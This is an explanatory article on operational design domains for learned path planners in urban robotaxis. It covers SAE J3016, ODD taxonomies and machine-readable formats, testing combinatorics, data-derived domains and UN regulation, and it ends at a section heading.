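# Operational design domains for learned path planners in urban autonomous vehicles

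## What is an operational design domain, and what does a learned planner do?

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a developer has designed an automated vehicle to drive, such as the streets it may use, its speeds, the weather, the time of day, and the traffic. For example, a driverless taxi's ODD might limit it to one part of a city and exclude snowstorms. Within the ODD, software called the planner chooses where the car should be over the next few seconds. Engineers used to write the planner's rules by hand, but developers now increasingly train a model on recorded or simulated driving instead. Because this learned planner is trained on examples rather than on the document that defines the ODD, the car can keep driving smoothly in conditions that its developer ruled out.

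### The definition, and one robotaxi

The usual definition of an operational design domain (ODD) comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. It defines an ODD as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These include, but are not limited to, environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions, and traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. Regulators and other standards bodies have copied the wording almost unchanged. A new edition (SAE International, 2026), published in September 2026, has plainer one-line descriptions of the levels of automation. According to its scope statement, J3016 is a taxonomy and not a safety standard, so following it does not settle how safe a car must be inside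 its domain.

Suppose a robotaxi's ODD covers mapped streets inside a boundary around the city centre, at up to 45 miles an hour, day and night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow, ice or standing water. This example is invented, but it is similar in form to those in J3016. Some of these limits are easy to check. For instance, the car can compare its position with the boundary on a map. Others are harder, because rain leads to flooding gradually and there is no clear point at which standing water begins.

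J3016 addresses such gradual limits in a note. Weather and lane markings can change quickly, and SAE International does not count every brief change as an exit from the ODD, since the driving system determines when a change requires a response. In the note's example, a car whose ODD requires visible lane lines crosses a short stretch where they have worn away. It steers by its map and the vehicle ahead until the lines return, and asks the human to take over only if they are missing for longer. The allowance is sensible for faded paint, but it lets the driving system decide when the car has left its ODD. On that reading, a car that failed to detect a flood would never have left its ODD. It is safer to say that a car exits its ODD as soon as conditions stop meeting it, whether or not the car detects the change.

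Evidence turns the list of conditions into a commitment. Under guidance from the University of York on assuring autonomous systems, a developer should show that the vehicle drives safely within the defined conditions and detects when they no longer hold. A developer who cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions may have to restrict them further. A small ODD can therefore reflect caution or limited evidence of safety.

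### The driving task and who must respond

J3016 defines the dynamic driving task as steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events and responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn and signals. The task does not include deciding where to go and when. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that can perform the whole task on a sustained basis.

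The levels of automation divide this work between person and machine. At Level 0 a person does all of it. At Level 1 the system supports the driver with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. From Level 3 upwards an ADS drives. At Levels 3 and 4 it drives within an ODD, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a human could, so the ISO standard for specifying ODDs, *Road Vehicles*, treats the Level 5 ODD as unlimited.

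The levels differ most in how they respond when something goes wrong or the car reaches the edge of its domain, which J3016 calls the fallback. At Level 2, the human has been supervising all along and resumes the full driving task, with or without a warning. At Level 3, the human may stop supervising but must stay able to take over. According to the J3016 table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, the ADS must determine whether it is about to exceed its ODD and, if so, ask the person to intervene in good time. It then keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person takes over.

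At Level 4, the ADS must reach what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition without help from anyone in the car. This is a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash when the trip cannot continue. Reaching it may mean stopping in the lane, pulling out of traffic or returning to a depot, depending on the failure and the surroundings. SAE International adds that an ADS may operate temporarily outside its ODD while it performs the fallback. For example, a robotaxi in standing water still has to drive somewhere and stop, so its planner needs at least some competence in conditions it was not designed for.

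Level 3 has made little progress in cities. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) describes systems that until recently worked only in good weather, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, on approved German motorways. BMW is dropping its system from the facelifted 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to do the same with two of its models. Cost, weak demand, slow regulation and domains so narrow that the system kept switching itself off all played a part. In cities, the ODD matters most for Level 4 robotaxis, which have no driver to take over.

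### From route to trajectory

A trip in the robotaxi starts with a route, a list of streets from pick-up to destination. J3016 classes finding the route as a strategic function, which is not part of the driving task. The next step is to choose a manoeuvre, such as changing lanes before a turn or waiting behind a delivery van. The last step of planning is to compute a trajectory, which is the series of positions and speeds that the car should pass through over the next several seconds. Steering and brakes then follow it. The planner computes a new trajectory many times a second, because a pedestrian may step off the kerb or the van may pull away. The car therefore carries out only the first fraction of each plan before the next one replaces it.

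This ordering affects where an operator can enforce a limit. Geographic limits are easy to enforce because if the route search contains only streets inside the boundary, the car will not plan a route outside it, however its planner learned to drive. A route does not show water on the road or a crowd around a corner. The car has to respond to these with a plan that covers only the next few seconds, at the stage where a learned model may be making the choice.

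A hand-built planner typically generates many candidate trajectories and scores each one for collision risk, comfort, progress and legality, using weights that engineers set. In a learned planner, a trained model determines the trajectory, alone or as one part of a larger network. Engineers can add a heavy penalty for standing water to a hand-built scoring function, but a trained model has no equivalent line of code to edit.

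### Three ways to learn a planner

The oldest method is imitation. Developers record human driving, cut it into pairs of a situation $s$ (road users, map, signals) and the trajectory $a$ that the driver then followed, and adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the planner $\pi_\theta$ to minimise its average error over the recorded set $D$:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\,\ell(\pi_\theta(s),a)\,]$$

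Here $\ell$ measures the distance between the planned trajectory and the recorded one. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, built ChauffeurNet this way in 2018. *Motion Planning & End-to-End VLM-Based Driving*, a personal survey page by vionwinnie, calls it Waymo's first major learned driving policy. The formula has no term for the ODD, so the domain can affect the result only through the choice of data in $D$, or through an input or training example that someone added to account for it.

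Reinforcement learning replaces the recorded answer with a score. The planner drives in a simulator, receives a reward $r$ at each step, and training adjusts it to maximise the expected total,

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $\gamma$, a number just below one, makes later rewards count for less. A developer might reward progress and penalise collisions, hard braking and running a red light. For this to work the simulation must be closed-loop, which means that the planner's actions change what it meets next. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) contrasts this with replaying a recording, in which the surrounding traffic moves but takes no notice of what the car does. The company's simulator, which Waymo (2026) introduced as the Waymo World Model, can begin with a real encounter with a wrong-way driver and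 continue it with generated camera and lidar images (lidar measures distance with laser pulses). Rare events thus become cheap to practise. A simulator can produce only the kinds of event that its makers or its own training data supply, however, and a planner loses nothing by leaving the ODD unless someone has written that into the reward.

The term "end-to-end" describes a network's structure more than its training, and such a network may learn by imitation, reinforcement or both. In the purest form, one model turns camera images into steering commands without producing a separate list of detected cars and pedestrians. Training can then tune every part of the model for the final driving decision, but engineers have fewer intermediate results to inspect or compare with a written condition.

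Some recent designs build on vision-language models, which have learned from large collections of images and text, in the hope that general knowledge will make up for missing driving data. In the same survey, vionwinnie describes EMMA, an end-to-end driving model based on Google's Gemini, as an example of this approach, and lists the computing time of such a large model as an obstacle to deployment. Waymo also finds that vision-language models are too slow for real-time control and lack spatial awareness on their own, and it uses one in an advisory role alongside a faster system.

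### What a deployed service discloses

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design with two encoders. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data for quick reactions, and the other is a vision-language model trained with Gemini. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the car. Slides in *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a conference talk by the head of Waymo's machine-learning platform, show the same arrangement. The vision-language model is meant for rare scenes. For example, if a vehicle is burning ahead and the lane beside it is clear, geometry alone would let the car pass, but the model can contribute a signal that prompts the car to turn around or take another route.

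The models that learn all this are too large to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller ones to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. Training combines reinforcement learning in simulation with corrected versions of real drives that an automated critic has flagged. The company once relied heavily on manual driving for its data, but its driverless mileage now far exceeds its manual mileage. By its own account, Waymo therefore uses a learned planner, and the planner learns increasingly from its own past driving.

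Waymo's 2025 post mentions a separate onboard layer that verifies each of the model's trajectories before the vehicle follows it. By August 2026 Waymo was calling this layer independent and "AI-based", and said it checked trajectories against physical constraints and traffic laws. Its independence is hard to judge because, in the 2025 post, the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". An error in the decoder could in principle affect both the plan and the check on it.

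Neither post gives the length of a trajectory, the rate of replanning, how often the layer rejects a plan or what the car does after a rejection. Neither mentions the ODD, so a reader cannot tell whether the layer would accept a lawful, collision-free trajectory that leads into conditions outside the domain. The posts are also not neutral. *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (Jones, 2025) treats the first as an attempt to build trust after deadly incidents involving pets.

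Other companies may rely more on a single network. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, warned of competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems. Because he works for a rival, his description is weak evidence of what Tesla, Wayve or Baidu, which also develop automated driving for city streets, run in their cars.

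### The domain is not the training data

Developers write the ODD. The training distribution, meaning the range and frequency of situations in the data, results from what they collected and simulated. A situation unlike that data is out-of-distribution (OOD), an abbreviation unhelpfully close to ODD. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate the two ideas in a study of runway detection for landing aircraft. In theory, they note, neither set need contain the other. For the robotaxi, this gives four cases:

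| Case | Example | Meets the written ODD? | Resembles the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside and familiar | A junction with traffic lights on a mapped street, in light rain | Yes | Yes |
| Inside but unfamiliar | A street parade on a mapped road | Yes | No |
| Outside but familiar | An ordinary street one block past the service area | No | Yes |
| Outside and unfamiliar | A flooded underpass | No | No |

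The parade is inside the invented ODD only because that ODD lists streets, speeds and weather but not crowds. The developer could exclude parades, but there will always be other events that nobody thought to list. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the conditions in which a system must work. A component that compares conditions with the written ODD would accept the parade, and only one that measures how unfamiliar the conditions are could raise an alarm.

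A street one block past the boundary looks like hundreds of others in the data, and the planner may handle it well. It is still outside the operational design domain, perhaps because the developer has not checked the map there or has no permit, and a measure of visual familiarity would not detect either reason. The flooded underpass should fail both the domain test and the familiarity test, provided that the sensors distinguish deep water from wet asphalt. Flooded roads have already led to one recall.

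In practice, the training distribution and the ODD overlap heavily. Developers usually specify an ODD first and then collect data to represent it, as aviation safety authorities recommend. Dario and colleagues therefore draw the training distribution inside the ODD in their diagram. Training on a robotaxi's driverless trips increases the overlap, because those trips take place almost entirely within the service area. Collecting data this way also leaves the planner with few real examples from outside the ODD, where it may need to drive during a fallback.

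A model can cope with an input unlike anything in its training and fail on one that looks routine. Dario and colleagues take this finding from earlier work by Guerin and others, and therefore add a third category for inputs on which the particular model performs unacceptably, whether or not they resemble its training data. This category can include an ordinary left turn in light rain.

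## How is an operational design domain written down?

An ODD is usually written as a list of attributes, such as road type and rainfall, with the values the developer allows for each. The attributes tend to come from a shared vocabulary, so that a city council and a manufacturer mean the same thing by "minor road". Some developers write the list as a table and others as plain sentences. A newer practice is to write it in a machine-readable format, so that a program can compare it with the conditions around a car.

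### A shared vocabulary

Much of the vocabulary goes back to BSI's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (2020), a specification from the British Standards Institution that engineers usually call PAS 1883. BSI sorts operating conditions under three headings:

| Heading | What it covers | Example of an entry |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, road types, lanes, surfaces, junctions, bridges, tunnels, street lights, road works | Lanes at least 3.7 metres wide |
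| Environmental conditions | Wind, rain, snow, fog, dust, light, radio links, satellite positioning | Rain up to 10 millimetres an hour |
| Dynamic elements | Density and type of traffic, presence of special vehicles, the car's own speed | Pedestrians and cyclists allowed |

BSI gives many of these attributes a unit. It suggests calling rain light below 2.5 millimetres an hour (mm/h), moderate up to 7.6, heavy up to 50, violent up to 100 and a cloudburst beyond that. The developer must also state the period and area over which the rate is averaged, because rain can vary within seconds and tens of metres. Suppose rain falls at 6 mm/h for 20 seconds and then stops for the rest of the minute. It averages 6 mm/h over those 20 seconds, which is moderate, but 2 mm/h over the whole minute, which is light.

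BSI grades snow by visibility rather than snowfall rate because it considers meaningful rates hard to define. It defines day as above 2,000 lux and night as below 1 lux. A city street under lamps usually falls between the two, in the range BSI calls low-ambient light.

A developer can choose how much detail to give, but the car must handle everything a broad entry covers. An ODD that allows roundabouts without specifying types therefore includes mini-roundabouts, double roundabouts and roundabouts without signals.

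BSI's taxonomy, PAS 1883, became the basis for ISO 34503, *Road Vehicles* (2023). The ISO standard also set requirements for the format of an ODD definition, which BSI had left open. BSI withdrew PAS 1883 in March 2025 and reissued it as *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503:2023 guide* (2025). The new guide has more detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain in space and time, and it adds attributes for types of motor vehicle and for vulnerable road users.

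The choice of format affects what an ODD can express. BSI's 2020 text includes a checklist with a row for each attribute, but BSI warns that such a table may miss dependencies between rows. A car might have a maximum speed of 70 miles an hour in dry weather and 40 in rain. Sentences can state such a rule, but they can also lose information. In one BSI example, from a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park, the checklist allows standing water in "small depths only", while the sentence version allows it with no limit on depth. Another BSI example allows curves with a radius below 1/500 of a metre, which is two millimetres. A person would guess that the intended limit was presumably a radius of at least 500 metres, but a program would apply the limit as written.

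### From sentences to code

In April 2025, ASAM, an industry association that sets standards for vehicle development, published OpenODD, a common machine-readable format for ODDs (ASAM, 2025). It leaves the ISO taxonomy in place and provides a data model that works with any taxonomy, along with rules for including or excluding conditions. A developer can write the ODD in YAML, a plain-text format for structured data, and convert it to a spreadsheet or to the language ASAM's members use to describe test scenarios. The same model can describe the current operational domain, meaning the actual conditions at a given moment, so that a program can compare those conditions with the ODD.

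Volkswagen uses OpenODD in its Level 4 programme, which is testing the ID Buzz van in cities such as Hamburg, Oslo and Austin. *Interoperability and cross‑domain collaboration take center stage at ASAM’s Technical Seminar 2026* (Iggulden, 2026) reports a talk by Andreas Richter, who manages engineering for the programme. He said people in the industry still confuse an ODD with a taxonomy or a service area. ASAM originally meant OpenODD for testing, but he said developers now need an ODD for approval and operation as well. AVSC, a consortium of automated-vehicle companies, similarly asks manufacturers to describe their ODDs precisely enough for customers, regulators and road operators.

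Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, showed how attributes become conditions that software can check. They turned the ISO taxonomy into a template in Pkl, a language that Apple developed for configuration files. In the template, each attribute has a type and often a range:

- Lane width is a number between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and is 2.7 unless the developer changes it.
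- The speed limit is a number between zero and a global cap of 30.
- The direction of travel is either right-hand or left-hand, with no default, so the developer has to choose.

A developer creates an ODD by filling in the template. In the example by Skoglund and colleagues, the region is Sweden, traffic drives on the right and the speed limit is 15. If the developer typed 45 by mistake, Pkl would report an error because the value is outside the allowed range. The developer can export the finished ODD to other formats or draw it as a tree for human reviewers.

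These checks cover only the document, so they can catch a mistyped speed but cannot show that 15 is a safe limit or that a car is keeping to it. Defaults are also risky because an attribute the developer never considered still receives a value. Skoglund and colleagues therefore advise developers to set safety-critical attributes explicitly.

Their template is restrictive, so the ODD includes only what the developer specifies. A permissive ODD includes everything the developer does not exclude. For example, if the ODD has an attribute for road surface and the developer does not mention cobbles, they are outside a restrictive ODD but inside a permissive one. Neither approach helps if the taxonomy has no attribute for the condition.

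The vocabulary can also change after an ODD is written. If a new edition adds a type of street to the urban group, an old ODD that allows "all urban roads" may now include it. Connected Places Catapult's *Design considerations for ODD ontology* (2021) proposes tying every ODD description to a single version of the language and showing users any change in meaning when they switch versions.

### A small urban ODD and two situations

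The robotaxi from the previous section may drive at up to 45 miles an hour (mph), by day or night, and in rain. To turn this into conditions for a program, its developer has to settle what "rain" and "night" mean. Suppose the developer allows rain up to the top of BSI's moderate band and requires at least 1 lux of light, which excludes unlit streets after dark. The developer also excludes road works and lowers the maximum speed in moderate rain. With speed $v$ in mph and rain rate $r$ in mm/h, that last rule is

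$$v \le \begin{cases} 45 & \text{if } r < 2.5 \\ 30 & \text{if } 2.5 \le r \le 7.6 \end{cases}$$

The car is inside this simplified ODD only if it meets all five conditions at once. The two situations below are invented:

| Attribute | Condition | Situation A | Situation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Distributor road (a link between main and local roads) or minor road | Minor road | Distributor road |
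| Rain rate | At most 7.6 mm/h | 1.2 mm/h | 4 mm/h |
| Light | At least 1 lux | 12 lux | 3,000 lux |
| Construction | No road works | None | None |
| Speed | At most 45 mph, or 30 mph once rain reaches 2.5 mm/h | 28 mph | 36 mph |
| **Result** | All five conditions hold | **Inside** | **Outside** |

Situation B is outside the ODD because it combines a speed of 36 mph with rain of 4 mm/h. The ODD allows 36 mph in dry weather and 4 mm/h of rain at lower speeds, so a checklist that tested speed and rain separately would have accepted the situation. The car can return to its ODD by slowing to 30 mph.

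The car may also have left the ODD without changing how it drove. It was inside the ODD at 36 mph in light rain, but outside it at the same speed once the rain reached 2.5 mm/h. To avoid this, the planner would have to start braking before the rain became that heavy, and measuring the rain from a moving car is a separate problem.

*VeriODD* (Rafie, Schindler and Rausch, 2025) automates this kind of test. It translates an ODD and a situation from YAML into logical statements and passes them to a solver, a program that determines whether any set of values can make all the statements true. The tool can also check an ODD on its own for contradictions. In the paper's example, a parking system needs a space longer than 12 metres on a curve. The ODD also excludes any space with a puddle or snow-covered surface if it is on the hard shoulder or partly in the car's own lane. A 13-metre space on the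 hard shoulder of a curve was long enough, but it was covered in snow, so the tool rejected it.

The same snow-covered space would pass if it were away from the shoulder and the lane, since the exclusion requires both conditions. The solver cannot determine whether the developer intended this. Rafie and colleagues tested up to 5,000 situations against a small ODD and one with 1,000 variables, and the running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of situations. They also tried the tool on confidential material from a carmaker and report that it worked as intended.

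A test of this kind can give the wrong answer when data is missing. If the rain sensor fails in situation B, the situation contains no rain rate. A solver that accepts any values that fit could then set the rain to zero and report that the car is inside its ODD. It is safer to check whether any possible rain rate would put the car outside. Here 4 mm/h would, so the program should not treat the car as inside.

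### The number of combinations

Comparing one situation with an ODD is cheap. It is much harder to show that the car drives safely throughout the ODD, because attributes multiply. Ten attributes with five values each give

$$5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$$

combinations, or about 9.8 million. At one minute of simulation for each, a single computer would need almost 19 years, although a thousand computers could finish in a week. With twenty attributes there are about 95 trillion combinations, and the same thousand computers would need roughly 180,000 years. Each combination also covers many different scenes. Light rain on a minor road at dusk does not determine whether a child runs out between parked cars.

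Removing one value from each of the ten attributes narrows the ODD and cuts the total to $4^{10}$, or about one million combinations. Testers can also cover every pair of values instead of every full combination. The original ODD has 1,125 pairs, and a single test covers 45 of them. Testing pairs would cover the clash between rain and speed in situation B, but it might miss a danger that appears only when low sun, a wet road and worn lane markings coincide.

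Koopman and Fratrik (2019), in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events*, listed factors that developers should consider when they validate an autonomous vehicle. They argue that developers must either exclude each combination of these factors or make sure the vehicle handles it. They add that low likelihood is a weak excuse for ignoring a combination, because in a large fleet unlikely things often happen to some vehicle. The safety case should address how far tests can cover the combinations.

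### What the lists leave out

A program can check every condition in an ODD and still miss one that nobody wrote down. Koopman and Fratrik considered typical ODD descriptions simplistic. Their example was a 2017 document from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that named road types, geography, speed and weather, and then "other domain constraints". Drawing on their work with a variety of autonomous vehicle projects, they tried to spell out those other constraints. BSI published its taxonomy a year later, and it has room for only some of them:

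| From Koopman and Fratrik's list | Place in BSI's 2020 taxonomy |
|---|---|
| Slope, camber and road roughness | Road geometry and surface |
| Electromagnetic interference | Interference zones and connectivity |
| Local differences, such as blue stop signs or horizontal traffic lights | Region and sign type, without this detail |
| Age and detail of the map | None |
| Social norms, and the ways in which road users negotiate who goes first | None |
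| How often each condition occurs, and which rare ones are in scope | None |

BSI lets developers add attributes, so they can fill these gaps once they notice them.

Koopman and Fratrik keep a separate list of objects and events that a vehicle may encounter inside its ODD. The objects include parades, funeral processions, street dining, farm animals, low-flying aircraft, and parking chairs, which residents put in the road to reserve a space. The events include civilians directing traffic, a police officer ordering the car to pull over, attacks on the vehicle, and people who cannot follow the rules, such as young children.

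The list rests on the experience of two engineers and gives no frequencies, so readers cannot tell from it which omissions matter most. Koopman and Fratrik call it "almost certainly incomplete". A developer could add a rule that excludes anything not on the list, but the car would then have to recognise things that nobody had described.

Even a very long list of attributes would reflect what people notice about a street. Ryan and McDermid (2024) point out in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up* that a written operating domain rests on human understanding of variation and of the system's likely limitations. A learned planner may be sensitive to other differences, such as an unusual reflection or an odd spacing of parked cars, for which none of these taxonomies has an attribute.

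### Deriving the domain from data

One response is to let recorded data define the domain. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded set of conditions as a point in a space with one dimension for each attribute. They surround each point $x_i$ with a smooth function that equals one at the point and falls towards zero with distance. They then combine these functions into a single score for any new set of conditions $x$:

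$$\alpha_i(x)=\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-x_i)^\top\Sigma_i^{-1}(x-x_i)\right), \qquad \alpha(x)=1-\prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(1-\alpha_i(x)\bigr)$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ controls how quickly the function falls in each direction, and $N$ is the number of recorded points. If two nearby points contribute 0.6 and 0.5, and all others are too far away to matter, the total is $1-0.4\times0.5=0.8$. The new conditions are inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set the threshold using held-out data and a tolerated rate of wrongly excluding good conditions. If the data also contain points marked as outside the domain, the method shrinks the functions near those points until the total at each one is low enough.

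Simpler shapes can include conditions in which no car has driven. Suppose the robotaxi's records contain trips at up to 45 mph in dry weather and at up to 30 mph in rain of 7 mm/h. The smallest convex shape that encloses these points also contains situation B, at 36 mph in 4 mm/h, even if no car ever drove in such conditions. This method places functions around the individual points, which can exclude situation B if the functions are narrow enough.

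Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial data and a real aviation case, so its value for city streets is still unproven. It derives the ODD from data, whereas the ODD is usually defined first and the data collected afterward. Because a record of someone driving on a street doesn't show that the planner drives there safely, someone still has to decide which records belong in the domain. The method also needs attributes that vary continuously, so it suits rainfall better than road type.

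### Describing the domain as probabilities

The method of Christensen and colleagues counts repeated records of the same conditions only once, so the resulting domain does not show how common those conditions are. Wiesbrock (2026) adds this information in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*. His motivating example is a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Its accuracy is 94% when tested on 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86% when those numbers are reversed. At the actual ratio in Germany, about three dogs to four cats, its accuracy is 90.7%. Similarly, a developer who tested a robotaxi mostly in dry weather could easily overstate how well it would drive in a rainy city.

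Wiesbrock starts with a structured description of the domain and adds the probability of each value, such as how often it rains. The modeller then writes functions to describe dependencies, such as how temperature depends on the season. An algorithm combines these into a Bayesian network, which gives the probability of any combination of values and can generate representative test cases. For ten attributes with five values each, the modeller enters 40 independent probabilities and some dependencies, while a full table would need almost 9.8 million entries.

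Wiesbrock's worked example is obstacle detection for automatic trains, with models of the weather, track, signals, crossing roads and people nearby. City traffic has many more kinds of road user, and a modeller would have to estimate how their behaviour depends on place, time and weather. Representative sampling also gives rare dangers little weight, so a set of 10,000 test cases would probably contain no example of a condition that occurs once in 100,000. The probability of a condition also doesn't determine whether the ODD allows it, since snow may be common in a city whose robotaxis must not drive in it.

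### Conditions without a threshold

Rainfall and street width can be measured on a scale, but the meaning of a police officer's gesture cannot. A raised palm may be a signal for the robotaxi to stop, or it may be meant for the cars in the next lane, depending on where the officer is looking, what the traffic lights show and what the officer did a moment earlier. Driverless cars will meet such gestures in ordinary service. In a 2025 white paper based partly on a survey of 378 police officers and other first responders, the US Justice Department's COPS Office and two partner organisations included traffic direction among the situations in which police may deal with automated vehicles.

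The developer could add a yes-or-no attribute for a person directing traffic. BSI's taxonomy has a similar attribute for police cars and ambulances, but it records only their presence. If the ODD excluded every junction with an officer in it, the car would leave its ODD just when it needed to follow the officer's instructions. The ODD could allow such junctions, but the attribute would not show whether the planner interpreted the officer's gestures correctly.

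Someone or something also has to decide whether the attribute is true. In a robotaxi, a trained model would probably do this by estimating, say, an 80% chance that the person in the road is directing traffic. The developer can set a threshold on that estimate, but the threshold applies to the model's confidence, not to what is actually on the street. If the model mistakes the officer for a pedestrian, the program will wrongly classify the car as inside its ODD.

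Unusual behaviour is even harder to define, because people recognise it by contrast with what they expect. A person standing in the road may be drunk, waiting to cross or guarding a parking space. Traffic law often relies on the same kind of judgement. Irvine (2023) cites phrases from road rules such as "slow down", which gives no speed, and "when it is safe to do so", which doesn't define safe.

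Some conditions, such as crowds or officers directing traffic, have no clear limit, so a developer can use a substitute that does, such as a ban on streets near a stadium for two hours after a match. The ban is easy to check and may avoid many of the officers and crowds. But it also excludes quiet streets where the car would have managed, and it doesn't cover an officer directing traffic around a broken signal elsewhere.

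There is a reasonable case for leaving events such as a gesturing officer out of the ODD. Koopman and Fratrik treat the ODD and the vehicle's response to objects and events as separate parts of validation, so the car may still have to handle the officer inside its ODD. The developer then has to show that the planner responds correctly, and meeting every condition in the written ODD would not be evidence of that.

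## What does the law require at the edge of the domain?

A manufacturer usually writes its own ODD. In some countries an authority must approve the vehicle before it goes on the road, while in others the manufacturer certifies the vehicle itself and the authority intervenes only if something goes wrong. When conditions no longer meet the ODD, the vehicle generally has to hand over to a person or bring itself to a safe stop. Regulators mostly require these outcomes and leave the method to the manufacturer, which may use a learned planner if it can supply the required evidence.

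### Two UN texts and their legal force

In June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations (WP.29) adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and draft UN Regulation No. 185, two closely related texts on automated driving that belong to different treaties.

Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It was not yet in force in late 2026. Under the notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than one fifth of the members object within six months, by the end of January 2027. It would take effect on the day of adoption, except in countries that objected or said they would not apply it from that date.

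The global technical regulation falls under a 1998 agreement, to which the United States belongs. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each member should start bringing some or all of the text into national law. A member that decides it cannot do so must explain why in writing. The regulation therefore puts no duty on a carmaker until a country brings the text into its own law.

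Both texts depend heavily on the safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with a single performance threshold that every vehicle must pass. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's co-chair of the drafting group told WP.29 that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer must also test its ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads.

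### Describing the ODD to an authority

The UN defines an ODD for each feature of an ADS, so a car with one feature for motorways and another for city streets has two ODDs. AAMVA (2026), the association of North American vehicle licensing authorities, read the draft as requiring manufacturers to define the boundaries, road types, weather, light and traffic density for which they have validated the system.

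The negotiators did not agree on a common vocabulary for describing ODDs. GlobalAutoRegs, which summarises the UN working papers, lists an ODD taxonomy among the matters that the first versions do not address. The taxonomy is now on the programme of a successor group, which has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and autonomous-vehicle developers in the United States, sees no need for more detail than ISO 34503 provides. It argues that manufacturers have good reason to be precise, because a loosely defined ODD leaves them with more to validate. The argument works only if someone checks the validation, because a manufacturer that certifies its own vehicle could write a broad ODD and test only part of it.

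WMG, a research department at the University of Warwick, proposed that the accompanying guidance mention dependencies between ODD attributes and between their values, such as the robotaxi's lower maximum speed in moderate rain. It also wanted the guidance to name traffic behaviour separately, because the definition of an ODD does not cover it. A robotaxi could therefore move to a city with similar roads and weather, but where drivers behave quite differently at junctions, and still meet every condition in its ODD.

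Under guidance wording proposed by the UK, an ADS must have strategies to detect and respond to instructions from police officers and other road safety agents. If the car cannot interpret a gesture, the manufacturer may rely on remote staff or let the officer drive the car.

An authority can also run its own tests to confirm the manufacturer's claims. The European Commission proposed guidance that would allow these tests inside the ODD, at its boundary or outside it. For the robotaxi, a tester might raise simulated rain from 7 to 9 millimetres an hour, past the limit of 7.6, and watch how the car responds. Such a test would be particularly useful for a learned planner, which may have few training examples from beyond the limit. The global regulation, however, lets each country choose whether to run confirmatory tests.

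### Leaving the ODD under the UN texts

The UN texts distinguish features that may call on a person to take over, roughly Level 3, from those that must operate without one, roughly Level 4. Some of the draft guidance implied that Level 4 features could meet a lower standard when stopping. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) objected and proposed wording that would require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location after an ODD exit while obeying traffic rules.

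WP.29 calls the resulting state a "mitigated risk condition", while J3016 uses the term "minimal risk condition". Canada's examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, which carry very different risks. A robotaxi stopped in a lane on a fast road may be at greater risk than one that drives another hundred metres in rain slightly heavier than its limit. In September 2026, Canada proposed requiring the ADS to select its stopping condition as well as try to reach it.

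Negotiators also disagreed over how the guidance should describe operation outside the ODD. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a subgroup's compromise, which replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and "accepts activation" with "activates". The compromise also adds "or" between two of the listed cases so that they read as alternatives.

The change from "violation" is sensible, because a sudden downpour can take a robotaxi out of its ODD even if the system has made no error. But the subgroup did not settle what should happen after an exit. In a September 2026 paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the UK listed open questions about when a feature should switch off after an exit or a stop, and set out three options for recording data after a driverless feature leaves its ODD. Without a good record, an investigator might be unable to tell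 whether the car failed to detect that it had left its ODD or detected this and kept driving.

The rules for handing control to a person also have gaps. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road safety group proposed an explicit rule that, when too little time remains for a safe transition, the car must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition rather than suddenly give control to an unprepared person. The UK found a broader problem in Regulation No. 185, where some requirements have no matching assessment provision and vice versa.

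The guidance remains a draft and cannot create new duties. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), WP.29 was due to consider it in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027. Authorities may therefore have to start applying Regulation No. 185 before they have an agreed interpretation of its terms.

### Rules in the EU, the UK, the United States and China

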